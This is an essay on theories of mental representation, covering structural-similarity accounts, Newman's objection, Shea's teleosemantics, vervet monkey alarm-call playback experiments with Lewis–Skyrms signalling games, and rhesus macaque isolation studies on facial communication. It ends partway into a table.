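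An irregular figure solves this problem. For example, measured from the first place, the second could be 4 kilometres east, the third 5 kilometres east and 3 north, and the fourth 2 kilometres north. The six distances between the places are then roughly 2, 3.2, 4, 4.5, 5.1 and 5.8 kilometres. Because these are all different, four brain states with the same pattern of distances can be matched to the places in only one way. A real brain has far more than four states, and their relations are probably very irregular, so an internalist can reasonably hope that ambiguities like the square's are rare.

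But the same four states also fit four musical notes if, compared with the first, the second is 4 steps higher, the third is 5 steps higher and 3 steps louder, and the fourth is 2 steps louder. The distances are the same as before, as long as a step of loudness counts for as much as a step of pitch. Four cups of tea would fit too, with degrees of temperature in place of pitch and spoonfuls of sugar in place of loudness. So we can use the irregular shape to match each state to a place only if we already know that the states are about places.

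According to Hendren and colleagues, researchers on colour similarity have appealed to the Yoneda lemma, a mathematical theorem from category theory. Roughly, the lemma is that all of an object's relations to other objects, taken together, characterise it completely. This doesn't explain what fixes content, because a representation's relations to others identify what it is about only if we already know what the others are about. Hendren and colleagues accept that a match in relations is necessary for two experiences to be the same but is not direct evidence that they are.

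### Newman's problem

The notes and cups of tea at least have relations that we would recognise as real. The mathematician Max Newman showed that the problem is much worse without some restriction on which relations count. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world and nothing about its intrinsic character.

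Newman first defines sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first system have its relation exactly when their partners have the second system's relation. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and join the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like knowing someone.

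He then points out that we can find a relation with any structure we like on any collection that has enough things in it. Take a spoon, the Moon, Napoleon and the number 7. To give them the structure of a ring, we define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the Moon, the Moon and Napoleon, Napoleon and 7, and 7 and the spoon. Russell himself defines a relation as just a set of pairs like this. So if we say that the world has a certain structure, but not which relation gives it that structure, we say almost nothing beyond how many things there are.

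Newman's point about knowledge applies equally to content. If structural correspondence were enough for representation, the rat's place cells would represent every collection with enough members, including collections of spoons and numbers. An internalist could reply that the cells represent only something that the arena, the notes and the tea have in common, such as "there are four things related in this pattern". Two rats with identical brains would share that content, whatever their surroundings. But unless we specify the relation, that content is true of any four things, so the cells could hardly ever misrepresent anything.

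We could allow only natural relations, such as distance or temperature. This would exclude Napoleon and the spoon, but not the tea.

### Shea's reply: the match has to do some work

Shea begins from the same difficulty. He remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already correspond to the towns, mountains and rivers of India under some pairing. The Survey of India was still a great achievement because distance on its maps, a relation that people can easily see, matched distance on the ground, a relation that mattered to the colonial government.

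He turns this into three conditions on content. The system's internal processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles. The things in the world, and the relation between them, must matter to the tasks the system performs. The match between the two relations must help explain directly how the system performs those tasks. The links between place cells meet all three conditions if the rat uses them to choose short routes to food. The colours of the cell bodies fail the first, because nothing in the hippocampus responds to them.

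Some close correspondences fail the test. A honeybee dances to show other bees the direction of nectar, and the differences between dances match the differences between directions. But a bee that follows a dance doesn't compare it with other dances, so she makes no use of this match. Shea thinks the dance instead gets its content from its correlation with the nectar's direction.

The same caution applies to the similarity matrix. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between information that is present in a brain state, information in a format that other parts of the brain could use, and information that they do use. For example, the eye's output contains enough information to identify an object, but later stages have to reformat that information before it is easy to extract. Computing distances between patterns of firing shows that a structure is present,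 but further evidence is needed to show that the animal uses it. Shea finds such evidence for human similarity judgements. People differ slightly in which objects they judge to be alike, and patterns in a person's brain activity predict these differences.

Shea calls the tasks that matter *task functions*. A task function is an outcome that a system reaches from a range of starting points and in a range of conditions, and that past results have helped to stabilise. He allows natural selection and learning from feedback to do the stabilising, as Millikan and Papineau do. He also adds the survival of the individual. A bacterium that tumbles off in a new direction when it meets a harmful chemical keeps itself alive, which is part of the reason why it is still there to tumble again. (Deliberate design can also produce task functions, but since designers already have minds, Shea leaves it out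 of his account of where content first comes from.)

All three natural routes involve history, though it can be very recent. On this theory, even a creature assembled by chance would start to acquire content soon after it began to learn. Shea considers ignoring the past and counting whatever *would* help the system survive. He objects that almost anything would help in some circumstances, and that a future benefit can't explain why the system behaves as it does now.

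This rules out the sweetness of tea as the content, because sweetness doesn't explain how the rat gets to its food, whereas distances between places do. Even if the links between place cells matched differences in light intensity more closely than they matched distances, Shea would still choose distances, because light could explain the rat's success only through its connection with where things are. The square's eight pairings also reduce to one, because each place cell correlates with a particular place as the rat moves about. Some indeterminacy remains, for instance about whether the cells represent absolute positions or positions relative to landmarks, but Shea thinks this is acceptable in such a simple system.

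Much of this theory is still internal, since the cells, the links between them and the processing that responds to those links are all in the rat's head. Internal structure also limits what the rat can represent accurately, because four states arranged in a square can't accurately map four towns along a straight road. But the arena, the food and the history of finding it are outside the head. Cummins describes a toy car that steers itself through a maze using a pin that runs along a slot in a card. The same card would guide the car through any maze of the same shape, so the card alone can't determine which maze it is about. Shea's theory is therefore externalist, despite the large part it gives to internal structure.

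### Content from experience

Other internalists would say that structure alone can't fix content, and that conscious experience supplies what is missing. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, their experience seems to present something red and round, and it would still seem to do so if they were hallucinating, with the same experience and no tomato. *Phenomenal intentionality* is the view that some content comes from the character of experience. Newman's problem doesn't directly threaten this view, because even Russell thought that we know more than the structure of our own experiences.

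One argument for the view is that its rivals have failed. In a discussion under Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, several philosophers say this of all attempts to explain content by causes, information or functions. One commenter notes that supporters of phenomenal intentionality often use this argument, but he considers it weak on its own. He is more impressed by the idea that the content of sensory experience depends on what is inside the perceiver, which, if true, would rule out both Fodor's and Millikan's theories.

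Supporters of phenomenal intentionality also argue from determinacy. We seem to think about rabbits, not about undetached rabbit parts or brief stages in the lives of rabbits. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a thought seems to have the same causal or informational relations to the parts as to the rabbit. Egan makes this point in the discussion, using cows. Supporters conclude that what it is like to have the thought must determine which of them it is about.

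The argument depends on experience being more determinate than the relations it replaces, which is doubtful. Eric Thomson asks in the same discussion whether you would notice if someone swapped your perception of a rabbit for a perception of undetached rabbit parts. If you wouldn't, experience doesn't distinguish the two either. Dan Ryder defends teleosemantics by arguing that we can best explain why a visual tracking system evolved by citing whole objects, not their undetached parts.

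The main objection to phenomenal intentionality is that it assumes what a theory of content is supposed to explain. An experience that presents the world as containing something red and round already has content, and we still need to explain how a physical system could have such an experience. According to Ramstead and colleagues, a theory of content is usually required not to use the notion of content in its explanation. A supporter can consistently reply that the content of experience is basic, but this gives up on explaining content in other terms, as the other theories try to do. Phenomenal intentionality also doesn't directly account for states that nobody experiences, such as the firing of place cells in a sleeping rat, or perhaps any state of a toad.

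Integrated Information Theory, a theory of consciousness developed by Giulio Tononi, might fill part of the gap. As Hendren and colleagues present it, the theory starts from features that every experience has and works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. A further conjecture is that how an experience feels corresponds to a structure of causes and effects within the system. Because the theory specifies the relation, its claims about structure are not empty in the way Newman described. But it is a theory of how an experience feels, so it might explain why a room looks spread out in space without explaining why the experience is of this room rather than an identical one next door.

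### A map nobody made

Suppose mud dries on a riverbank and the cracks happen to match the street plan of Lisbon, but nobody has noticed. If correspondence were enough for representation, the mud would be a map of Lisbon and, by Newman's argument, of a great many other things. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, it represents nothing, because nothing has ever used it and it has no function.

Then a lost traveller sees the likeness and follows the cracks to the station. It now seems natural to call the mud a map of Lisbon, although the mud itself has not changed. An internalist can fairly object that the mud gets its content from the traveller's own thoughts about Lisbon, as any paper map does from its reader's thoughts, and that a map in the head has no such reader.

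Shea thinks something similar could happen without a reader. Neural activity sometimes settles by itself into a repeating cycle. A ten-step cycle might happen to match the ten main stages in a plant's yearly life. If an animal's brain came to use the short intervals in the cycle to work out the longer intervals between the plant's stages, and the animal found food as a result, the cycle would represent those stages on Shea's theory, despite its accidental origin.

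Use also makes error possible. A crack that matches no street in Lisbon counts as a mistake only once the traveller uses the cracks as a map, for example if she follows it and ends up facing a wall.

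## Vervet alarm calls: content that takes a sender and a receiver

An alarm call has a producer as well as a consumer, unlike the lost traveller's map, which nobody made. In the toad, both are inside one head, so where the producer ends and the consumer begins is partly a matter of interpretation. With alarm calls they are different animals, so researchers can record the caller and film the listeners separately.

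### The playback experiments

In the 1960s Tom Struhsaker noticed that vervet monkeys in Amboseli, Kenya, give different alarm calls to different predators. They give short tonal calls to leopards, low staccato grunts to eagles and high-pitched "chutters" to snakes. Monkeys on the ground run up trees at the leopard alarm, look up or run into dense bush at the eagle alarm, and look at the ground around them at the snake alarm. But the listeners might have seen the predator themselves, so the calls may not have caused these responses.

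To find out, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, hid a loudspeaker near wild vervets and played recorded alarms when no predator was around. They ran 88 trials and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. For trials with monkeys on the ground, the table counts those in which at least one monkey showed more of a given behavior after the call than before.

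| Alarm played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The result for snake alarms is the clearest. Leopard alarms sent monkeys up trees in fewer than half the trials, and the difference from eagle alarms fell just short of statistical significance. The monkeys also tended to look towards the loudspeaker and scan their surroundings, as if they wanted more evidence.

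At the time, many researchers thought that animal calls expressed only how aroused the caller was. If so, the monkeys' responses should have varied with a call's length or loudness. Seyfarth and colleagues played long and short versions of each alarm, and in a second set of trials made the three types about equally loud. The monkeys still responded differently to the three types.

*Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) describes a later reanalysis of the original recordings, in which a statistical procedure matched 98.7% of the females' alarm calls to the right predator. But the figure fell to 71.4% when the researchers added similar-sounding calls from fights. Males bark at both leopards and rival groups, and the two kinds of bark overlap a good deal. Snowdon points out that researchers have found clear predator-specific alarms in only a few other species, so vervets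 may also be unusual.

### From the response to the content

The playbacks show that vervets can learn something from a call alone, but they can learn from other sounds too. Fischer's team flew a drone over West African green monkeys, close relatives of the vervets. The monkeys gave calls very similar to the vervets' eagle alarms, and some ran for cover. Over the next few days, the team played the sound of the drone through a loudspeaker, and the monkeys scanned the sky, much as vervets do when they hear an eagle alarm.

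The hum was a *cue*, something that happens to be informative. A *signal* is something that selection favoured because of its effect on receivers. Fischer doubts that being signals makes monkey calls much like words, and compares their meaning to the way smoke means fire. On a teleosemantic theory the difference between cues and signals matters, because a call can be false, unlike the hum or smoke.

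Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* applies Millikan's approach to meerkats, which also have separate alarms for different predators. The same reasoning works for vervets. Climbing a tree at the leopard alarm helped past listeners when there was a leopard, so the alarm means that there is a leopard. Infant vervets sometimes give the eagle alarm to a falling leaf, which on this account is a mistake.

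Vervets occasionally give the leopard alarm to a cheetah, and the alarm's content is less clear in these cases. If climbing trees also saved past vervets from cheetahs, cheetahs are part of the explanation too. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, accept for this reason that content can come in degrees. They imagine a snake alarm that has mostly helped against snakes but has given some protection against wild dogs, and they give both animals a share in its content. "Leopard" may therefore be shorthand for something like "predator that you escape by climbing". Donaldson (2007), in *The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world*, offers a model that fits this reading, since a small set of signals tends to evolve so that each covers a group of situations.

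On this theory, a call's content also depends on who the receiver is. Fischer suggests that a male's bark may advertise his stamina, which might deter a predator as well as a rival. If barks spread because leopards that heard them gave up, the leopard was a receiver, and the bark might mean something closer to "I am strong and I have seen you".

Two kinds of history seem to be involved, with natural selection contributing more to how vervets call and experience more to how they respond. Infants call at leaves and pigeons although adults don't, so they can't have copied this from adults. The drone experiment also suggests that the link between flying threats and the call is largely inborn. Responses to calls, however, develop over an infant's first six months and depend on learning.

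### Two predators, two calls, two escapes

Nothing about a bark makes it a better warning of leopards than of eagles. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described how an arbitrary sound could acquire a meaning. In his *signalling game*, a sender can see the state of the world but can only send signals, while a receiver can act but perceives only the signal. Lewis assumed that the players were rational. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) replaced their reasoning with natural selection or trial-and-error learning, so the game could apply to monkeys or even bacteria.

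Suppose there are two predators (leopard and eagle), two calls (bark and grunt) and two escapes (climbing a tree and hiding in a bush). Each predator turns up half the time. The right escape is worth 1 to both the caller and the listener, and the wrong one is worth 0. Suppose also that the two monkeys are close relatives, so the caller benefits when the listener survives.

| | Listener climbs | Listener hides |
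|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1 | 0 |
| Eagle | 0 | 1 |

In a northern population, callers bark at leopards and grunt at eagles, and listeners climb at a bark and hide at a grunt. In a southern population, callers bark at eagles and grunt at leopards, and listeners hide at a bark and climb at a grunt. Monkeys in both populations always escape. The table below shows the average payoffs when we mix callers and listeners from the two populations. It leaves out the calls because they have no payoff by themselves.

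| | Northern listener | Southern listener |
|---|---|---|
| Northern caller | 1 | 0 |
| Southern caller | 0 | 1 |

In the north, a caller's payoff drops from 1 to 0 if it alone adopts the southern rule, and to ½ if it alone barks at everything. Listeners do equally badly if they change alone. The northern convention is therefore a *strict Nash equilibrium*, meaning that anyone who changes strategy alone does worse. The southern convention is one too, and the game has no other strict equilibria.

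Skyrms models evolution with the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the amount by which its payoff beats the average. Suppose everyone follows one of the two rules, and let *x* be the share of callers who are northern and *y* the share of listeners who are. A northern caller earns *y* on average and a southern caller earns 1 − *y*, which gives

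d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1).

Northern callers therefore become more common whenever more than half the listeners are northern, and northern listeners become more common whenever more than half the callers are. An even split is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, and almost every starting point leads to one convention or the other. Two animals can also reach a convention by learning. If each success makes them slightly more likely to repeat what they just did, they end up with one of the two conventions with probability one.

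Signalling is less certain to evolve when one predator is much more common than the other. If 80% of the predators are eagles, a listener that always hides gets an average payoff of 0.8 while ignoring every signal. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, reports that when a few offspring of each type mutate, populations can get stuck in this state once the more common predator accounts for more than about 78 or 79% of encounters. Higher stakes can make up for rarity. If escaping a leopard is worth four times as much as escaping an eagle, always hiding and always climbing are equally good (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4), and listening is worthwhile again.

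### A caller in the wrong population

If a northern monkey moves south and nothing inside it changes, it will still bark when it sees a leopard. Its new neighbours will hide in the bushes, which is the wrong response to a leopard. Does the bark mean "leopard" or "eagle"?

If content depends on the caller's history, the bark means "leopard" and is true, since such barks exist because they helped northern listeners when there was a leopard. If content depends on the present listeners, the bark means "eagle" and is false, since southern monkeys hide when they hear barks only because barks there have occurred when eagles were present. Millikan's theory requires a producer and a consumer that have adapted to each other, and this caller and these listeners have not.

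An English speaker who offers a German a "gift" is in a similar position, since *Gift* is German for poison. We would normally say that the speaker told the truth in English and the German misunderstood. The same answer works for the monkey if we treat the bark and the brain state it causes in a southern listener as separate representations. The bark means "leopard" and is true, while the brain state means "eagle" and is false. This also fits Millikan's view that a signal keeps its function when nobody responds as they should.

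Birch's proposal in *Propositional content in signalling systems* gives a different answer. It defines a signal's content as the information the signal would carry at the nearest equilibrium where each state of the world has its own signal. One migrant hardly moves the southern population away from its convention, so the migrant's bark means "eagle" on this proposal. That seems right if we want to know what southern monkeys normally use barks for, but it implies that the migrant is wrong about a leopard in plain view.

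An internalist can accept most of this. The migrant's brain state can be about a leopard in both places, and the listeners' brains explain why its bark has different effects in each. The example shows only that we can't tell what a call communicates by looking inside the caller. A harder case for the internalist is a southern-born monkey that a freak mutation has made internally identical to the migrant, so it too barks at leopards. On a theory based on the caller's lineage, its bark is a southern eagle call given by mistake, while the migrant's identical bark is a correct leopard call.

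Real vervets probably don't have opposite conventions. Their alarms are still very similar to those of green monkeys, although the two species last shared an ancestor about two million years ago. Real listeners also learn quickly, so southern monkeys might soon discover that this neighbour barks at leopards.

### How much information is in a call

Skyrms describes a signal's content without mentioning functions. A signal carries information about a state of the world if the state's probability given the signal differs from its overall probability. Suppose that in 100 encounters with predators, 20 are with leopards and 80 with eagles. The caller barks at 18 of the leopards and, by mistake, at 2 of the eagles. A bark then raises the probability of a leopard from 0.2 to 18/20 = 0.9 and lowers that of an eagle from 0.8 to 2/20 = 0.1.

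Skyrms measures each change by dividing the new probability by the old one and taking the logarithm to base 2, so that each doubling adds one bit and each halving subtracts one:

- leopard: log₂(0.9/0.2) = log₂ 4.5 ≈ +2.17 bits
- eagle: log₂(0.1/0.8) = log₂ ⅛ = −3 bits

The bark's informational content is this pair of numbers. The total amount of information is their average, weighted by the new probabilities, which is 0.9 × 2.17 + 0.1 × (−3), or about 1.65 bits.

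These numbers are the same for all 20 barks, including the two at eagles. Skyrms uses them to give the signal a content that can be true or false, namely that the actual state is one of those the signal has not ruled out. A bark rules out neither predator, so it means "leopard or eagle", which is true every time. This is the disjunction problem again, with eagles in place of cows on dark nights. If the caller had never barked at an eagle, the bark would have meant "leopard", but then the caller would have made no mistakes. Birch shows that no signal can be false on this account. A bark at an eagle would be false only if its content ruled eagles out, and it can rule them out only if the caller never barks at eagles.

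We might relax the rule and say that a bark means "leopard" if it makes a leopard at least 90% likely. Birch mentions an objection to such thresholds from Dretske. Suppose a bark makes it 90% likely that the predator is a leopard and, independently, 90% likely that it is close. The chance of a close leopard is then only 81%, so the bark would mean "leopard" and "close" without meaning "close leopard".

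Skyrms does recognise *misinformation*, which a signal carries when it moves probabilities in the wrong direction, as a bark does when there is an eagle. But Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, argues that a true signal can also move probabilities in the wrong direction. A call that monkeys used for both leopards and snakes would raise the probability of a snake even when the predator was a leopard, yet "leopard or snake" would be true. Godfrey-Smith suggests treating the new probabilities as the content and measuring how far they are from the truth. On this measure, the bark is about 0.15 bits from the truth when there is a leopard and 3.3 bits when there is an eagle. This gives degrees of accuracy, but inaccuracy is not always a mistake. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because one in ten of the days with that forecast stays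 dry.

Information in this sense also doesn't depend on what listeners do. If northern callers were paired with southern listeners, the calls would carry just as much information as before, but every listener would choose the wrong escape. Shea and colleagues therefore define a separate *functional content*, which depends on the states that help to keep a signal in use. With the payoffs from the first table, a listener without calls does best by always hiding, for a payoff of 0.8. Climbing at a bark earns 1 if there is a leopard and 0 if there is an eagle, so responding to barks is worthwhile only because of the leopards. The functional content is "leopard", and the two barks at eagles are false.

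This also covers lies, such as the false alarm a male vervet sometimes gives when a rival male approaches. Birch objects to treating all false signals as malfunctions, because a liar's calling mechanism may be working properly. But the fake alarm is still false if its content depends on why listeners respond. They respond because most alarms are genuine, and if fakes became too common, listeners would do better to ignore the call.

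### Describing and directing

In the north, barks are associated with both leopards and climbing, so a bark could mean "there is a leopard" or "climb a tree". Millikan thinks simple signals like this mean both. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. In her theory, the descriptive content is fixed by what the receiver needed, and the directive content is the response the signal is supposed to produce. When a hen finds food and clucks, the cluck both describes where the food is and directs the chicks to come and eat it.

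The vervet experiments make the directive half harder to state. Eagle alarms made some monkeys on the ground run into cover and some monkeys in trees run out of the tree. No single movement fits both cases, so the instruction would have to be something like "do whatever protects you from an eagle", which we can't specify without mentioning the eagle. The descriptive content is the same wherever the listener is.

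Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if Millikan is right about simple signals, every possible representation must both describe and direct. On Millikan's theory, a representation always has a receiver, and some condition always explains the receiver's success, so the representation always has descriptive content. It is also always supposed to help its receiver do something, which by her definition gives it directive content. Millikan doesn't want this result, because she thinks that some human thoughts only describe and others only direct. The double content of simple signals was also supposed to explain where pure descriptions and pure commands came from, and it can't do that if every representation has both kinds of content.

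The natural reply is that complex thoughts have no particular effect. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, for example, might lead someone to fetch it, lend it or conclude that a friend has returned it. Artiga answers that the theory defines the belief's content as what all these uses need in order to succeed, so it has to assume a definite set of uses, which are the effects the belief is supposed to produce.

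This seems too quick, because a set of uses that depends on whatever else the person wants and believes is hardly an instruction. Millikan could say that a thought has less directive content the more uses it has. Artiga's objection is stronger for commands. "Close the door!" should be a pure command, but it can succeed only if there is an open door, so on this theory it also describes the door as open. Millikan's possible reply about complex thoughts doesn't help here, because a command still has a condition for success.

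## Monkeys reared in isolation: what the facial-expression experiments found

Vervets seem to need less experience to give an alarm call than to respond to one. In the 1960s, psychologists raised some infant rhesus monkeys without any contact with other monkeys. Their experiments allow a similar comparison between making facial expressions and responding to them.

A monkey needs at least three abilities to communicate with its face. It has to *produce* an expression by moving the right muscles together, and *use* it in a suitable setting, such as grimacing at a monkey that outranks it. It also has to *read* another monkey's expression, responding in a way that fits what that monkey is about to do or has noticed. An unusual upbringing could damage one of these abilities and leave another intact.

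Gordon Burghardt makes a similar distinction in his chapter of *How Animals Communicate*. He thinks we should ask separately about the form of a signal, how often an animal gives it and what sets it off, instead of asking whether the whole behaviour is innate. For example, squirrel monkeys raised by surgically muted mothers still called normally, even though they had never heard their species' calls. Trainers can use rewards to change how often a monkey calls, or to make it call when a light comes on, but Burghardt knew of no evidence that this changes the form of the call.

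Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first described the isolation method in the early 1960s. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a review of this research, distinguishes total isolation, in which an infant can't see, hear, smell or touch other monkeys, from partial isolation, in which it can't touch them but can see, hear and smell them. The experiments were controversial, and ethical rules would probably forbid them today, so the small number of animals tested is unlikely to grow much.

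### Avoiding a shock by watching a face

Robert Miller's group at the University of Pittsburgh ran the best-known test of how monkeys reared in isolation communicate. Bardo (1976), in *An Attempt to Find Auditory Communication in the Squirrel Monkey*, describes how the group developed it. In 1958 the group worked with monkeys that had learned to press a bar to remove another monkey from view and avoid a shock. Once the shocks stopped, the monkeys gradually stopped pressing. Weeks later, when they saw the other monkey receive a shock, they immediately began pressing again, although they had not been shocked themselves. Seeing a rabbit receive a shock had no such effect.

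The group then divided the task between two animals. Each monkey first learned on its own to prevent a shock by pressing a bar when it noticed a warning. The researchers then gave only the warning to one monkey, the sender, and only the bar to the other, the receiver. In the 1963 version, the animals sat in separate rooms, and a television screen showed the receiver only the sender's head and face. If the receiver didn't press the bar within six seconds of the warning, both monkeys got a shock.

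The pairs avoided 89% of the shocks, compared with 94% when each monkey had both the warning and the bar. A receiver could also have avoided shocks by pressing constantly, so the researchers compared presses during the six-second warnings with presses in equally long periods between them. They found many more during the warnings.

Bardo's own experiment shows why this check matters. He tried the task with two squirrel monkeys that could hear but not see each other. In one session the receiver avoided 14 of 25 shocks, but it pressed the bar 124 times, so often that Bardo estimated it would have avoided all 25 by chance.

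Normal monkeys, like isolates, sometimes fail to read another monkey's expectation from its face. In 1966 Miller's group replaced the shock with a sugar reward, and some receivers did badly. The senders' heart rates had changed much as they did in training, so the group attributed the poor performance to the receivers.

The sender can't see the receiver, so it has no audience. Its face may be a cue that the receiver exploits, like the drone's hum in the green monkey experiment. The task tests whether a monkey's face changes when it expects a shock and whether another monkey can use that change, but not whether a monkey directs the right expression at the right individual.

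### Three isolates and three wild-born monkeys

Miller, Caul and Mirsky published their experiment on monkeys reared in isolation in 1967. Arthur Mirsky gave an account of it the next year in a conference volume, *Environmental Influences* (Glass, 1968). The group got three isolates from Harlow, who had taken them from their mothers within 24 hours of birth and kept them in total isolation for twelve months. For the next three years, the isolates had many chances to mix with other isolates and with normal monkeys of all ages. They interacted very little, and became more aggressive when they did. They were four or five years old when they arrived in Pittsburgh, where the group compared them with three wild-born monkeys of similar age.

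When tested alone, the monkeys reared in isolation learned to avoid the shock as well as the wild-born monkeys did. According to Bardo, the two groups' heart rates did not differ significantly. The isolates could therefore learn what the warning meant, and their bodies reacted to it normally.

The monkeys reared in isolation failed when the only warning was another monkey's face. Mirsky writes that they were "totally incapable" of responding to other monkeys' faces, either by pressing the lever or with a change in heart rate. The abstract of the 1967 paper calls them "defective senders", and Mirsky says they were very seriously impaired in the messages they sent.

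| Sender | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wild-born | Wild-born | The receiver used the sender's face to avoid shocks |
| Wild-born | Isolate | The receiver failed to use the sender's face |
| Isolate | Wild-born | The sender's face was of little use to the receiver |
| Isolate | Isolate | The receiver failed to use the sender's face |

The third row of the table shows that other monkeys did not read the isolates' faces normally, although people sometimes describe the isolates' problem as a failure of reading alone. It is less clear how bad the isolates were as senders. Mirsky's wording suggests that their reading was worse than their sending, while Bardo emphasizes their sending and calls them "almost totally ineffective". Neither gives a success rate for wild-born monkeys watching isolates, so some useful information may still have got through.

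The result also doesn't show what was wrong with the isolates' faces. An isolate's face might have stayed blank during the warning, moved so much at other times that its response to the warning didn't stand out, or changed in a way that no normal monkey's does. The last possibility is less likely if the change was consistent, since with enough trials a wild-born receiver could perhaps have learned that an odd twitch meant a shock, much as the green monkeys learned about the drone. A record of presses can't distinguish these possibilities because, as Bardo points out about his own monkeys, the task measures the success of a pair, and each animal's success depends on the other's.

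### Was it the faces, or the isolation?

Isolation damages more than communication. Mirsky noticed signs that the isolates' bodies were not regulating water properly. When restrained in the test chair, one isolate emptied its water bottle as fast as anyone could fill it. Harlow's laboratory then checked eight monkeys that had spent six months in total isolation and found that they drank about 50% more than monkeys raised with mothers and peers.

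The isolates had learned to avoid the shock on their own, so they weren't too unhealthy or frightened to cope with the basic task. This is the best evidence that they had a particular problem with faces, but it isn't conclusive, because a light coming on is much easier to notice than a small change in a moving face. A fairer comparison would have asked the isolates to predict the shock from something equally subtle on the screen that wasn't a monkey. Neither Mirsky nor Bardo mentions such a test. An isolate that avoided looking at the screen would also have failed to press, and its heart rate wouldn't have changed.

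Another possibility is that isolates were poor senders because they felt less. *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys' affective responding* compared adult monkeys that lived alone during the experiments with others that had social contact. Those living alone took food from beside threatening objects sooner and more often, and showed less emotional behaviour. They were also mostly calmer than the others with a human in the room, but reacted most strongly when the person stood close and stared. So a monkey's current housing can affect its expressions, even if it grew up normally. The heart-rate result is evidence against the idea that Miller's isolates felt less, although a monkey's heart could react normally while its face did not.

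Mirsky concluded that monkeys must learn to communicate in early infancy or not at all, because three years in the company of other monkeys had not corrected the isolates' deficit. That is a lot to conclude from three isolates, even though testing them with several partners gives more data about each one.

The isolates' social contact after isolation was also far from normal. Mirsky cites experiments in which socially normal monkeys could tell isolates from other monkeys and avoided them. Brandt and Mitchell (1973), in *Pairing preadolescents with infants (Macaca mulatta)*, found that preadolescent monkeys directed less social behaviour at isolate infants than at controls. If others shun an isolate because it behaves oddly, it has fewer chances to learn, and its failure years later may be partly due to its treatment after isolation.

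### What monkeys and people can do without seeing faces

Gene Sackett's 1966 experiment seems to support the opposite view. He raised infant rhesus monkeys in isolation and showed them slides of monkeys doing various things, along with pictures of other subjects. The infants responded most to pictures of threatening monkeys and of other infants. In about the third and fourth months, the threat pictures disturbed them, and they rarely touched the lever that displayed those pictures. O’Callaghan, Whitehouse and colleagues note in *Maternal care predicts facial expression processing in macaques* (2025) that early findings like this suggested that monkeys perceive facial expressions innately.

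No monkey had ever threatened these infants and then attacked them, so they can't have learned their fear in that way. But Miller's task required more than being upset by a threatening monkey, because the receiver had to connect a change in the sender's face with a separate danger, a shock that was about to arrive. Sackett's infants had also been looking at pictures of monkeys since early in life, and Miller's isolates had not. The two results are therefore compatible, since monkeys may be born with a fear of threats and still need experience to make wider use of faces.

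There is also some evidence that isolates respond to too many things as threats. Mirsky reports that a monkey that has not learned to interpret others' gestures will, for example, treat a sexual invitation as threatening. This can't fully explain Sackett's result, because his infant monkeys responded differently to different pictures.

Monkeys reared in isolation can produce at least some facial expressions. Some rhesus monkeys that spent their whole first year alone later met strangers in brief pairings. They were fearful and didn't attack, but they made many threats. Normal monkeys also make threats they don't carry out, so this isn't clearly a mistake. Still, an animal that threatens often and never attacks may be able to make the expression but not use it well.

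June Leonard found much less damage in stumptail macaques, a related species. For *Personality, Dominance Experience, and the Development of Social Behaviour* (1980), she separated infants from their mothers at eight days old and isolated them until they were three months old. She then tested them with slides and recorded calls, and introduced them to other infants. They could give every communication signal she examined, and did so in suitable emotional settings. They also seemed to recognise particular signals from other stumptails. They could combine signals into more complex behaviour, such as enlisting help in a fight involving several animals.

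Production, use and reading all appeared to survive isolation. But these infants spent a quarter as long in isolation as Miller's monkeys, and had eight days with their mothers first. Afterwards they lived with peers in groups that Leonard arranged, which gave them some of the experience that Miller's isolates missed. The standards for reading were also very different. An infant that backs away from a threatening partner has responded sensibly, but it hasn't shown that it could use a stranger's face on a screen to predict a shock. The species may differ as well. The safest conclusion is that a young stumptail doesn't need to see other monkeys between its eighth day and the end of its third month to produce the signals.

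Japanese macaques pass on feeding habits from one generation to the next, and some songbirds pass on songs. But Peter Marler and Andrew Gordon, writing in 1968 in the same volume as Mirsky, knew of no monkeys or apes that passed on a visual or vocal signal this way. This fits the idea that young monkeys don't learn to make a grimace by copying one, though it leaves open how they learn when to make it.

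People blind from birth are a better test than isolated monkeys of whether expressions have to be copied, because they have never seen a face but have usually had plenty of social contact. O’Callaghan and colleagues cite evidence that blind children produce expressions similar to those of sighted children. So children can learn to smile, or simply begin to, without having seen a smile.

This evidence shows how people produce facial expressions, but nothing about how they read faces, since blind people can't see them, and little about how they use expressions. A blind baby's parents see it smile and respond with their voices and hands, which could teach the child when smiling has an effect. Mirsky thought something like this happens to all infants. On his view, a baby's smile starts as a mere movement and becomes a social signal only after the mother has responded to it as a sign of pleasure.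 Similar smiles in blind and sighted children don't count against his view, because both have parents who respond.

### Ordinary differences between mothers

Since total isolation does so much general harm, it would help to know whether smaller differences in upbringing affect how monkeys process faces. In three experiments, O'Callaghan and colleagues measured how long 83 captive rhesus macaques, aged 1 to 16 years, looked at pictures.

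| What the monkeys saw | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
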